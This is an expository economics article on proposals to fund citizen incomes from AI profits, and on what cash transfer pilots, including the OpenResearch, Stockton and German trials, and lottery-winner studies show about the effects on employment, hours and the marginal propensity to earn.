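# What Cash Transfer Experiments Reveal About Work and Risk-Taking Under AI-Funded Income

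## AI-funded income and the evidence that bears on it

AI-funded income is a regular payment to people that comes from the profits, economic rents or public ownership of artificial intelligence and automated capital, rather than from taxes on wages. Economic rents are income beyond what it takes to keep a resource or asset in use, such as the extra profit a company earns from market power. Interest in the idea has grown with the expectation that AI will do much of the work people now do for pay. If that happens, many households will need income other than wages.

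People who received a lasting income from AI profits might quit their jobs or cut their hours. They might also start businesses, train for something new, hold out for better work, or worry less. Nobody has yet lived on such an income long enough to show which, so economists draw on evidence from people who got money in other ways: participants in basic income pilots, lottery winners, heirs, residents of places that pay a public dividend, and unemployed workers whose benefits changed when a government changed the rules.

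People use "basic income" loosely for several kinds of payment. An unconditional cash transfer is money that comes with no requirement to work, look for work or spend it in a set way. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular unconditional payment to every member of a population. A guaranteed income is also regular and unconditional, but it goes to a selected group, usually people on low incomes, and usually for a limited time. Most American experiments test guaranteed income. OPB's *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid* (2024) reports that early advocates talked about paying everyone, while the recent trials are much smaller and aim at poorer households.

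### The proposals and the first pilot

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has changed the form of the proposal several times. In 2016 he wrote about giving people enough money to live on. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) argued for taxing companies and land because these assets would make up most of the value in a world where software does most of the work. He later suggested "universal basic compute", in which each person would hold a slice of an AI model's computing power to use, resell or donate. TechSpot's *Sam Altman envisions future where universal basic income* reported this as a possible successor to cash. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Altman no longer thought fixed cash payments alone would be enough and favored giving citizens an ownership stake in what AI produces.

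OpenAI proposed a version of AI-funded income in an April 2026 policy paper. The plan is a Public Wealth Fund for every citizen, including "those not invested in financial markets" (quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). AI companies would donate shares to start the fund, and Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) gives industry estimates of between 1% and 5% of each company. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to take 50%, but OpenAI's Sam Altman told him he could not support that figure, according to *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026).

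All of this is still some way from a monthly payment. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's own ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". In July, a person familiar with the talks about a 5% government stake in OpenAI called them very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, went a little further in October. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a fund, subject to stockholder approval, and mentions payments to specific populations as something the fund might explore.

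In an April 2026 post, Elon Musk called for "universal HIGH INCOME" by federal check as the best answer to unemployment caused by AI (The Washington Times, 2026). He added that prices would not rise because AI and robotics would increase the supply of goods by far more than the supply of money. He did not give an amount or name a tax to fund it. Two months earlier, Rogelberg (2026) had noted in *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional* that Musk had offered little detail, and the post did not add much. *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, on the website of the basic income scholar Karl Widerquist, calls the inflation forecast possible but naïve.

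A share in AI's output would pay more when AI companies do well and less when they do badly, and a slice of computing power would be worth whatever buyers will pay for it that month. A fixed check is easier to plan around, but it lasts only as long as a legislature keeps voting for it. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, warns that technology companies could use a guaranteed payment to win acceptance of disruption while ownership stays in a few hands, a worry that applies more to checks than to shares. Either design would also have to cover the cost of paying everyone, which Diamandis (2026), in *You’re Going to Own a Piece of AI*, puts at $2.7 trillion a year for $10,000 per American adult.

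A small program, the AI Dividend, has started making payments. According to an announcement carried by the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), it provides an unconditional $1,000 a month for a year to between 25 and 50 workers who have lost pay, jobs or opportunities to AI. What We Will, a nonprofit that advocates for such workers, runs the program with another nonprofit, the AI Commons Project, which Gizmodo's *A program is now sending basic income payments to AI-impacted workers* identifies as a subsidiary of the Fund for Guaranteed Income.

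Despite the name, AI profits do not yet pay for the AI Dividend. The nonprofits are funding it from an initial $300,000, which is exactly enough for 25 people at $12,000 each, with nothing left over for running costs. They hope to hand out $3 million in 2026 by pushing the major AI companies to contribute. BIEN attached a note that the program does not meet its definition of a basic income, which has to go to everyone; it is a guaranteed income for a chosen group. It is also too small to settle much about work. Hours differ so much from one person to the next that fifty recipients could not reveal a change of an hour or two a week, even beside a well-chosen comparison group. (Alex Bores, a New York politician who ran for Congress in 2026, has a separate plan also called an "AI dividend". Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) describes direct payments that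 would begin only if AI displaces American workers on a meaningful scale.)

### A budget equation for work

Economists usually start from a budget equation, which gives the amount a person can spend at each possible number of working hours:

c = (1 − t)wh + T

Here c is consumption over some period, such as a month; w is the hourly wage before tax; h is hours of work; and T is the transfer, money the person receives regardless of what they do. The rate t is the share of each extra dollar of earnings that the person loses to taxes and to reductions in benefits as earnings rise. The equation leaves out saving and borrowing. Two quantities matter for the decision to work: T, which is what the person can spend without working, and (1 − t)w, which is what one more hour of work adds.

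Suppose someone earns $20 an hour, works 160 hours a month and pays a quarter of their earnings in tax. With no transfer, c is 0.75 × $20 × 160, or $2,400. If the person also receives an unconditional $1,000 a month, they can work the same hours and spend $3,400, or cut back to about 93 hours and still spend $2,400. An hour of work still pays $15 after tax, so any change in hours comes from having more money, which is called an income effect. The income effect lowers hours if people want more free time as they get richer, which most economists expect, though the equation does not imply it.

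A different program might guarantee the same worker $1,600 a month but withdraw 50 cents of it for each dollar earned. At the old 160 hours, the worker earns $3,200 before tax, which reduces the benefit to zero and leaves consumption at $2,400, the same as with no program. But giving up an hour of work now costs only $5, because the worker loses $20 in pay, saves $5 in tax and gets $10 of the benefit back. If the worker cuts hours in response, the cut is a substitution effect, which is a change in work caused by a change in what an hour pays after tax and lost benefits.

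In practice the two effects often occur together. A cut in w means the person loses less pay by taking time off, which pushes hours of work down, but it also makes the person poorer, which pushes hours up, so total hours can rise or fall. The same is true of a rise in t, unless a compensating payment leaves the person able to afford the old choice, as the $1,600 guarantee does in the example. An economist can therefore learn little from a finding that "people worked less" under some program without knowing which terms of the equation the program changed.

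The usual measure of the income effect is the marginal propensity to earn, or MPE: the change in earnings for each extra dollar of unearned income available in a period. Earnings normally fall when unearned income rises, and it is convenient to give the size of the fall as a positive number:

MPE = −Δ(wh) / ΔT

In a hypothetical example, if the worker with the unconditional $1,000 cuts their hours from 160 to 150, their earnings fall by $200 before tax and the MPE is 0.2. After tax, their earnings fall by $150 and the MPE is 0.15, so two studies of identical behavior can report different MPEs.

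The words "available in a period" matter even more. If someone wins $100,000 and then earns $500 less each year, dividing $500 by the whole prize gives 0.005, which looks like almost no response. If the winner spreads the prize over 20 years, it adds $5,000 to each year's income, ignoring interest, and the MPE is 0.1. The number of years is an assumption, so researchers who choose different numbers get different MPEs from the same data.

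Average hours can also fall because some people stop working (the extensive margin) or because those who still work put in fewer hours (the intensive margin). If hours fall by 5% in a group of people who each worked 40 hours a week, one in twenty may have stopped working, or everyone may have cut back to 38 hours. The MPE would be about the same in both cases, but people who stop working also give up experience and contacts that might have led to a higher wage later.

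The equation describes a person choosing hours in a known job at a known wage, so it leaves out some of the hoped-for effects of a lasting income. A liquidity constraint is a shortage of cash or credit that stops someone from making a worthwhile investment, such as buying equipment for a business or finishing a course. Regular transfers might ease this constraint and eventually raise earnings. Transfers can also act as downside insurance, raising a person's income when a risky choice fails. Someone with no savings who leaves a job to open a shop, and then loses the shop, has c = T with a transfer and c = 0 without one.

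### What each kind of evidence varies

Pilots temporarily raise the transfer, T, for a small number of people, usually without changing the wage or the tax rate. When organizers choose recipients at random, comparing them with the people not chosen gives a clean estimate of the money's effect. Rogelberg cites a count by the Stanford Basic Income Lab of 163 pilots in the United States, 41 of them active at the start of 2026. Many are short. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) describes payments of about $1,300 a month in the San Francisco Bay Area that ran for a year. The OpenResearch study, which Altman helped to finance, ran for three years.

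Temporary payments have a weaker income effect than permanent ones. A payment of $1,000 a month for one year totals $12,000. A 35-year-old who saved it and spread it over the next 30 years would have an extra $400 a year, which is little reason to quit a job. A permanent payment of $1,000 a month would provide $12,000 every year. Recipients who don't save may react more strongly to temporary payments than this calculation implies, but they also know they will need a job when the payments stop. One year of payments also gives little support to someone opening a business that takes three years to break even. A pilot may therefore understate both how much a lasting income would reduce work and how much it would encourage people to start businesses.

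A big lottery prize changes the winner's wealth permanently. Chance picks the winners from among ticket holders, so comparing them with other players is almost as reliable as an experiment. But the winner's neighbors don't receive money too, so local wages, prices and customs stay the same. Prizes also tend to come as lump sums, which raises the problem of how many years to spread them over. Inheritances are similar in size and permanence, but heirs can often expect them and may adjust their work in advance.

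A public dividend raises T for everyone in a place, year after year. The best-known example is the dividend Alaska pays its residents from its Permanent Fund, which the state built up from oil money. OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* names that fund as a model for sharing the gains from AI. Paying a whole population at once can produce general equilibrium effects, which are changes in wages, prices, demand and jobs that a small pilot would not cause. People spend the money in local shops, for example, and the shops may hire. Musk's claim about inflation concerns an effect of this kind. Studying a dividend is therefore more realistic than running a small pilot, but the comparison is weaker. Because every resident gets the dividend, researchers have to use other places to estimate what would have happened without it.

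Unemployment insurance pays people only while they are out of work, so T depends on h. If the worker in the example loses the job and draws a benefit of $1,200 a month, returning to full-time work at the old wage raises monthly income from $1,200 to $2,400, half the gain there would be without the benefit. Longer or larger benefits therefore combine an income effect with a substitution effect. An unconditional payment, which continues after the person finds a job, should discourage work less than a benefit of the same size that stops. Unlike an unconditional payment, unemployment benefits also depend on a record of past employment, which many young workers lack, as the economist Ioana Marinescu pointed out to Rogelberg. Still, benefit reforms show better than the other sources how people look for work when they have some money coming in and less need to take the first offer.

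### Two differences from an AI-funded income

None of these sources reproduces an income paid for by AI profits in an economy where AI does much of the work. One difference is where the money comes from. A government that funds a UBI by taxing wages has to raise the tax rate t to raise the transfer T, so workers feel a substitution effect as well as an income effect. Donors fund most pilots, and recipients' tax rates don't change. Funding a UBI from AI profits could in principle leave t unchanged too. The OpenAI Foundation lists several ways to do this, including windfall mechanisms, public wealth funds and a shift of taxation from labor toward capital and economic rents. In an essay that Knight quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax. Whether such sources can raise enough money, and how collecting it affects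 investment and prices, are separate questions from how recipients behave.

The other difference is the demand for human labor. The budget equation treats h as the worker's choice, and most of the evidence comes from places and years in which most people who wanted a job could find one. If AI lowers w, or if employers offer fewer hours at any wage, a person may be out of work without having chosen it. Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* proposes policies that depend on how much unemployment AI causes and how long it lasts. If the rise is brief, the proposal is to insure workers against lost income and help them into new jobs through extended unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If joblessness turns out to be large and persistent, a small universal dividend funded by a tax on the digital sector could grow into an income guarantee, with less emphasis on employment.

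A lower wage also makes a given transfer larger relative to earnings. At $20 an hour, $1,000 a month is less than half of the example worker's take-home pay. At $8 an hour, full-time work at the same tax rate brings in $960 a month, which is less than the transfer.

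## How monthly cash payments change employment and hours

The OpenResearch study is the most thorough American experiment on how unconditional monthly payments affect work. From November 2020 to October 2023, two nonprofits paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 people in and around Dallas and Chicago, and $50 a month to a control group of 2,000. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the effects on work, with estimates revised in January 2026.

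The participants were between 21 and 40, with household incomes of up to three times the federal poverty line. Their household income averaged about $29,900 a year, so the larger payment raised it by roughly 40%. At the start, 58% of participants had a job, 57% had children at home and a third lived with a partner. The organizers left out people who lived in subsidized housing or received certain federal disability benefits, because they might have lost that help if they took the extra money.

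Most participants signed up after being offered "$50 or more" a month by letter. Everyone then received $50 a month until 1,000 people were randomly chosen to get the larger sum, so those who disliked filling in surveys could drop out before the comparison began. Few left afterwards, with 97% answering the main survey 18 months into the payments and 96% answering the one at 30 months.

### Less work, more leisure

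Recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job than people in the control group, 63% of whom had one. They also worked 1.3 fewer hours a week. The control group averaged about 30 hours, counting people without jobs as working zero. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate, was 1.7 points for employment and 0.6 for weekly hours. Both effects are more than two standard errors from zero, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

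Employment rose among both recipients and the control group during the trial, which began during the pandemic. In surveys, recipients' employment rose from 58% at the start to an average of about 72% while the payments ran, and the control group's rose from 59% to 74%. The payments reduced employment only relative to what it would have been without them. Some recipients left jobs, and others who were out of work took longer to start one.

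Most of the effect came from people not having a job, and little came from shorter working weeks. Vivalt and colleagues point out that many low-paid jobs give workers little say over their hours, and 44% of the participants with jobs said at the start that they would rather work more or fewer hours. Those who left work mostly left their main job, not a second or third one. Recipients were also 4.2 percentage points more likely to report a health problem or disability that limited the work they could do. That gap was no longer significant by the last survey, and it may exist only because people with more money saw a doctor more often.

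To find out where the time went, the researchers asked participants to record whole days in a phone app, in 15-minute steps. The diaries show about 1.4 fewer hours of work a week, close to the survey figure. Most of that time went to leisure, non-commuting travel and a mixed category of other activities. The researchers could rule out even small increases in childcare, exercise, job search and self-improvement. They found no improvement in job quality and no clear rise in new businesses. Wellbeing improved, but the gain faded after the first year.

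Partners also worked less. When the researchers added partners' hours to participants' hours, the fall was 2.5 hours a week instead of 1.3. The additional 1.2 hours is an average over all participants, including the two thirds who had no partner at home, so it implies a cut of roughly three and a half hours for each partner. That would be a large response, but it is uncertain because the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes they examined.

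### From lost income to the MPE

Recipients got $950 a month more than the control group, or $11,400 a year. Vivalt and colleagues estimate that recipients' own yearly income, leaving out the transfer, fell by about $1,800 relative to the control group, and that their households' income fell by about $3,200. Dividing gives the marginal propensity to earn:

Individuals: MPE = $1,800 / $11,400 ≈ 0.16

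Households: MPE = $3,200 / $11,400 ≈ 0.28

A household therefore gave up 28 cents of other income for each dollar it received, and 16 of those cents came from the participant.

Both dollar figures involve some judgment. When asked for a single total, recipients reported $2,400 less individual income than the control group; when asked about each source of income in turn, they reported $1,400 less. Replacing the survey's wage figures with employers' reports where available raised the second estimate to $1,800, of which $1,600 is wages. For the rest of the household, the surveys included only the single-total question, which gave a loss of $4,300. The researchers reduced this by the same proportion as the individual figure, which had gone from $2,400 to $1,800, and got $3,200. The household MPE is therefore less certain than the individual one.

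The division also assumes that recipients used all the money as it arrived, whether to buy things or to work less. If they had saved $5,000 of it over the three years, they would have had only about $9,700 a year to use, and the two MPEs would be 0.18 and 0.33. Recipients' net worth barely changed, which supports the assumption. However, their reported spending rose by only 30% of the transfer, and even after adding the lost income, more than 40% of the money is unexplained. Vivalt and colleagues think people underreported their spending, as they commonly do in surveys.

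If recipients did use nearly all the money, they seem to have treated it as ordinary income for as long as it lasted. Standard theory predicts that they would instead have spread it over their lifetimes, saving about 90% of it and spending only about $95 more a month. A short pilot may therefore understate the response to a permanent income by less than that theory implies, at least among people with little money.

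### Employer records and the timing of the effect

Vivalt and colleagues calculated the 4.1-point fall in employment using state unemployment insurance records where they could, and survey answers for people who had not agreed to share their records. Employers report each worker's pay to the state every quarter for these records. Recipients were 2.3 points less likely than the control group to have a job according to the surveys, and 6.6 points less likely according to the records.

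The records miss a good deal of contract and gig work. If recipients had swapped regular jobs for such work, the records would show a fall in employment that the surveys would not. The researchers looked for this swap and found no evidence of it. The two sources also cover different people, about 1,900 in the records and nearly 3,000 in the surveys. And some people who quit a job while receiving $1,000 a month may not want to say so in a survey. Employers have no such reason to misreport, so the true fall in employment is probably larger than the surveys alone suggest.

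The effect on employment grew for most of the three years. Pathways to Work, a federal review of employment programs that rates these findings "High" quality, reports an employment gap of 3.7 points in the sixth quarter and 7.0 points in the eleventh, based on employer records. In the surveys, the gap was 0.4 points at month 18 and 2.9 points at month 30. Recipients may have been losing touch with the labor market or slowly finding other things to do.

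Recipients seem to have started catching up toward the end of the payments. They did more to look for work in the final year, and in some of the last quarters Vivalt and colleagues could no longer distinguish the gap from zero. After the payments stopped, the employment gap in the records was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

People in their 20s, people without a bachelor's degree, and people whose household income had been above the poverty line appear to have cut back on work more than other recipients. The younger recipients may have been studying, since their enrollment seems to have risen a little. However, neither that increase nor most of the other subgroup differences are clear enough to rely on.

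### One set of pilots, several averages

Employment rose in some other American pilots and fell in others. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted 122 pilots that began between 2017 and 2025 and paid out $481 million in total. Only 30 assigned the money at random and published an effect on employment. Corinth and Mayhew, who work at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, found that employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across those 30. In the four pilots with at least 500 recipients, which together had 55% of all the recipients, it fell by an average of 3.2 points.

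The first of these averages weights a pilot with 100 recipients the same as BIG:LEAP in Los Angeles, which had 3,202. It also depends heavily on Denver, where the reported gain was 20 points. Without Denver, the average is 0.1 points. At the other extreme, employment in a pilot in Montgomery County, Maryland, fell by 19 points. When the pilots are weighted by number of recipients, the average change across all 30 is a fall of 0.4 points.

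Small samples alone can produce a spread this wide. Half of the 30 pilots had 151 recipients or fewer, and the median control group had 175 people. In the 26 pilots where Corinth and Mayhew could calculate attrition, an average of 37% of participants stopped responding. If a pilot of median size loses that share of each group, and about half of those who remain have jobs, the standard error of the difference in employment is about 7 percentage points. An effect would then have to reach about 14 points to be distinguishable from chance. The 30 published effects have a standard deviation of 8.4 points, not much more than chance would produce if cash had the same effect everywhere.

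Losing participants can also bias a result. Suppose the money has no effect and 50 of the 100 people in each group have a job. Every recipient answers the last survey, but in the control group 20 of the people with jobs and 10 of those without don't answer. The survey then shows 50% of recipients working and only 43% of controls (30 out of 70), an apparent gain of 7 points. Researchers cannot check for this bias without another source, such as employer records, and almost all the pilots that followed their recipients used only surveys.

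Stockton, California, ran the best known of the small pilots, the Stockton Economic Empowerment Demonstration (SEED), which paid $500 a month for two years beginning in February 2019. SEED's *Employment* reports that the share of recipients with full-time jobs rose from 28% to 40% in the first year, compared with a rise from 32% to 37% in the control group. The recipients' gain was 7 percentage points larger, but they had started 4 points behind and finished only 3 ahead. *Preliminary Analysis* (West, Castro Baker and colleagues, 2021) reports a core research sample of 100 recipients and 200 controls. With groups that small, the standard error on the final gap alone is about 6 points.

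In the later journal article, *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency*, West and Castro (2023) counted stay-at-home parents and caregivers as employed, so a recipient who left a job to look after a child would still count as employed. Uneven dropout is another problem, since about 55% of the recipients but only 35% of the control group remained at the end of the study. The first-year figures have an advantage over most of the evidence from other pilots because they end in February 2020, just before the pandemic.

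All 30 pilots ran at least partly during the pandemic or its aftermath. Comparisons within a randomized trial are still valid, because both groups lived through the same events. But many households were also receiving stimulus checks and, in the second half of 2021, monthly payments for their children. An extra $500 might matter less to a family already getting that much help, or it might add enough to let a parent stay at home. Corinth and Mayhew found no clear link between a pilot's dates and its result, though the estimates are so noisy that they would have had trouble detecting one.

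*Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a September memo from the Economic Security Project, gives a very different impression. The group advocates guaranteed income and helped to fund the Stockton pilot. Its memo reviews more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash strengthens employment, citing a substantial rise in full-time work in "nearly 60 percent of programs with relevant findings".

A count of favorable pilots ignores the size of each pilot and its effect, and the result depends on which pilots and outcomes are counted. In Corinth and Mayhew's 30 trials, employment rose in 13, fell in 15 and did not change in two, so a simple count of those would not favor cash either. One of the two with no change is Ithaca, New York, which the Economic Security Project cites for a 10-point rise in full-time work. Both figures can be right, because the employment rate does not change when part-time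 workers move to full-time jobs. But Ithaca had only 110 recipients, and a 10-point change in a group that size could easily be due to chance.

The memo also mixes randomized trials with pilots that only followed their own recipients. It reports that employment rose from 37% to 66% during a pilot in Seattle and from 49% to 63% around one in Saint Paul, but gives no control group for either. These gains are poor evidence that the money helped, because employment among OpenResearch's recipients also rose, from 58% to about 72% over a similar period, and the control group shows that more of them would have been employed without the $1,000. The only finding the memo cites from that trial is that single parents in Texas and Illinois were 18% less likely to work two jobs, which it presents as a gain in family time.

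Weighting pilots by size is the better method, but a large sample reduces only random error. BIG:LEAP, which accounts for 30% of recipients in the 30 trials, lost 55% of its original sample. The best evidence for a fall of 3 or 4 points comes from OpenResearch, which found one of that size with a large sample, employer records and very little dropout.

### A German trial with no fall in employment

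Germany's Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen looks like a counterexample. Starting in June 2021, the nonprofit Mein Grundeinkommen paid recipients €1,200 a month for three years. According to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*, the study had 122 recipients and around 140,000 private donors. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 recipients with 1,580 controls.

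More than two million people applied. The researchers drew their sample from applicants aged 21 to 40 who lived alone, had a personal income of €1,100 to €2,600 a month and had not been out of work for more than a year. Most had steady jobs. The researchers sorted people into groups of 32 with similar characteristics and picked two recipients at random from each, which made a small treatment group more informative. They tracked employment through social security records.

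Employment among recipients was 0.3 percentage points lower than it would have been without the money. Full-time employment was 5.1 points lower, and part-time employment was 3.0 points higher. Recipients reported working 1.3 fewer hours a week, and employers spent €145 a month less on them, including taxes and social insurance. None of these differences is statistically significant by the usual standard, although the fall in full-time work comes close. WU Vienna, where one of the study's leaders is a professor, says the study found neither a significant increase in part-time work nor a general withdrawal from the labor market.

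That is accurate, but with 107 recipients, the trial could have missed a sizable effect. The 95% confidence interval for employment runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 5, which includes the 4.1-point fall in the OpenResearch study. The estimated cut in hours is the same in both trials. The €145 drop in employers' costs equals 12 cents per euro transferred, close to the 16 cents per dollar that individual American recipients gave up.

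The two trials differ more in how people cut back on work than in how much. A German recipient with a steady full-time job who wanted more free time could apparently get it by going part-time. American recipients more often had no job at the start or had fixed hours, so those who wanted more free time would tend to leave a job or not take one. This explanation fits the numbers in both studies, though neither tested it directly.

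### What might explain the differences

Adding the German trial to Corinth and Mayhew's list makes it possible to check roughly whether the amount of the payments or how long they lasted explains the results. The table shows the four largest American pilots, Stockton, and Baby's First Years, which paid $333 a month to low-income mothers of newborns.

| Pilot | Recipients | Total paid to each | Months | Change in employment (points) |
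|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG:LEAP, Los Angeles | 3,202 | $12,000 | 12 | −4 |
| Chelsea Eats, Massachusetts | 1,067 | $2,700 | 9 | +0.2 |
| OpenResearch | 1,000 | $36,000 | 36 | −4.1 |
| Compton Pledge, California | 695 | $12,000 | 24 | −5 |
| Baby's First Years | 400 | $25,300 | 76 | −1 |
| Stockton, California | 131 | $12,000 | 24 | +7 |
| Germany | 107 | €43,200 | 36 | −0.3 |

Across all the pilots, Corinth and Mayhew found no relationship between the effect on employment and the size of the payment relative to household income. Two of the pilots do fit the expectation that smaller payments have smaller effects. Chelsea paid the least and had no effect on employment. In Baby's First Years, mothers in the main group got about $313 a month more than those in the comparison group, about a third of the difference in the OpenResearch study. If employment falls in proportion to the payment, it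 should have fallen by about 1.4 points, which is close to the reported 1 point and far too little for a trial of 1,000 mothers to detect. But Compton paid about half as much per month as OpenResearch and reported a larger fall in employment.

The combination of short pilots and survey data explains more. The median pilot lasted 15 months. If OpenResearch had stopped at month 18 and relied on surveys, it would have reported a fall of 0.4 percentage points and would have had to conclude that $1,000 a month had no effect on employment. Many of the smaller pilots could have missed a similar effect. Los Angeles is an exception. Surveys there showed employment falling by 4 percentage points within about a year, but more than half of the sample was missing, so that figure may be too high or too low.

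The size of the response probably also depends on who is in the pilot. Participants in the average pilot had household incomes of about $19,200, well below the OpenResearch average. Within the OpenResearch sample, better-off participants cut back more on work, and Corinth and Mayhew found a modest tendency in the same direction across pilots. Very poor recipients may still need every hour of work they can get. Corinth and Mayhew also found somewhat larger falls in pilots with more married participants, which is consistent with the response of partners in Texas and Illinois. The German recipients lived alone, so they had no partners at home whose hours could fall.

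Results differed even between pilots with similar participants. Pilots in Gainesville, Florida, and Durham, North Carolina, both paid only people who had been in prison, and each had a little over 100 recipients. Employment rose by 6 percentage points in Gainesville and fell by 3 in Durham. With groups this small, chance alone is enough to explain the difference.

Changes during the two three-year trials may be a better guide to the effects of a lasting income than the trials' averages. German recipients reduced their work most between roughly the seventh month and the end of the second year, and less in the last six months. In the OpenResearch study, the gap in work between recipients and the control group also grew, then seemed to narrow before the payments ended. If people were returning to work because the payments were about to end, the effect of a permanent income would be closer to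 the largest gap in each trial than to the three-year average.

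## How lottery wins and inheritances change earnings

A lottery win is close to a pure increase in the transfer, T, because it doesn't change the winner's hourly wage. In the United States, a large prize can push the winner into a higher tax bracket, but mostly in the year of the win. If the winner is still earning less three years later, the income effect is the likely reason.

A big prize can also provide income for decades. OpenResearch paid each recipient $36,000 over three years, or $12,000 a year. A 45-year-old who wanted that much each year through age 80 would need about $290,000 up front, assuming savings earn 2.5% a year after inflation. Most prizes are smaller, but winners can choose how long to make the money last.

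### American winners

In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income* (2023), Golosov, Graber and colleagues matched US tax records to the forms that report large lottery prizes. Their main sample has about 90,700 people aged 21 to 64 who won at least $30,000 between 1999 and 2016. They compared the change in winners' earnings with the change among people who had not yet won but later would. Before the win, earnings in the two groups moved together. Comparing winners with people who never won gave almost the same result.

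Lottery winners' wages fell by about $3,600, or 10%, in the first full year after the win and were still down five years later. For each $100 of after-tax winnings, households earned about $2.30 less per year. The drop was $1.30 for the quarter of winners with the lowest incomes before the win and $3.10 for the quarter with the highest.

Poorer winners were more likely to stop working. An extra $100,000 lowered employment by 5.2 percentage points among the poorest quarter of winners and 2.3 points among the richest quarter. A low earner who quits gives up less pay, and many high earners cut back without quitting. Some of the lost earnings came from changing jobs instead of working less, because winners became slightly more likely to move to a lower-paying employer and less likely to move to a higher-paying one.

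### Turning a prize into a yearly income

To get from these figures to a marginal propensity to earn, economists need to know how much of the prize a winner uses each year. One method, annuitization, assumes that winners spread the money evenly over the rest of their lives. The yearly amount is:

A = L × [r / (1 + r)] / [1 − (1 + r)^(−N)]

Here L is the prize after tax, r is the interest rate and N is the number of years the money has to last, counting the current one. Golosov and colleagues assume an interest rate of 2.5% and a life of 80 years. For a 45-year-old who wins $100,000, N is 36 and A is about $4,140. (Dividing $100,000 by 36 would give only $2,780, because it ignores the interest on the money not yet spent.) If the household then earns $2,340 less a year, the average in the American data, the MPE is:

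MPE = $2,340 / $4,140 ≈ 0.56

The same prize is worth about $3,260 a year to a 25-year-old and $6,030 to a 60-year-old, so the same cut in earnings would give an MPE of 0.72 for the younger winner and 0.39 for the older. In practice, older winners cut their earnings more. Once Golosov and colleagues account for each winner's age, the MPE is similar for winners above and below 46 and averages 0.52.

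People might not spread their winnings evenly, so the second method, capitalization, estimates how much they used each year from the interest, dividends and other capital income on their tax returns. Suppose savings earn 5.4% a year, the rate the researchers used, and a winner reports $5,400 of capital income one year and $5,292 the next. The winner would have had about $100,000 at the start of the first year and $98,000 at the end. That year they used $5,400 in returns and $2,000 of savings, for a total of $7,400 minus any tax on the returns.

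The average increase in yearly unearned income is about $7,500 under annuitization and about $8,300 under capitalization. The similarity suggests that American winners, on average, save most of a prize for later years. The MPE is about 0.5 under either method.

For each extra dollar of unearned income in a year, household earnings fall by 52 cents. Taxes on those earnings fall by 11 cents, so take-home pay falls by about 42 cents, and the household spends the remaining 58 cents of the extra dollar. Earnings fall by 31 cents per extra dollar in the bottom income quarter and by 67 cents in the top quarter.

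### Why other lottery studies find less

Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, studied three Swedish lotteries with more than 5,500 prizes above 100,000 kronor (about $14,000). They compared people who had the same chance of winning a given amount. For every 100 kronor won, winners earned about 1.07 kronor less per year before tax over the next five years, and their earnings were still lower after ten years. When spouses' earnings were included, the drop was 1.32 kronor.

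One of these lotteries paid some winners in monthly installments for 10 to 50 years, which is about as close as a lottery gets to a guaranteed monthly income. These winners reduced their earnings by about as much as winners of a lump sum of equal value.

In the published version of the paper, Cesarini and colleagues (2017) report a lifetime MPE of 0.17 for someone who wins at age 20 and 0.04 for someone who wins at 60. These figures aren't directly comparable with 0.52 because they measure the share of the whole prize that a winner gives up in after-tax earnings over a lifetime. They come from a model in which people retire at 65 and die at 80, so a 60-year-old winner has only five more years in which to earn less, and the money also has to last through retirement.

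Golosov and colleagues recalculated the American MPE to match the Swedish measures one step at a time:

| What the MPE counts | Interest rate | United States | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household earnings before tax | 2.5% | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Winner's earnings before tax | 2.5% | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Winner's earnings before tax | 1.5% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Winner's earnings after tax | 1.5% | 0.41 | 0.14 |

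Swedish taxes account for much of the difference in the last row. When a Swedish winner earns less, the government bears much of the loss, and the winner may also collect more in benefits. But taxes do not explain why earnings before tax also fall less in Sweden. When taxes are high, an hour off costs a worker less take-home pay, so a Swede who spent the same share of a prize on free time as an American would give up more pre-tax pay.

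Part of the remaining gap may come from the research design. When Cesarini and colleagues ignored their data on the draws and used only the size and timing of each person's wins, their estimates rose by about half. The American researchers have to use a similar method because US tax records do not show who entered which draw. If this method inflates their estimates by as much, it would account for more than half of the difference between the two countries. Before they won, winners closely resembled people who won later, which is some evidence against a bias that large but does not rule it out.

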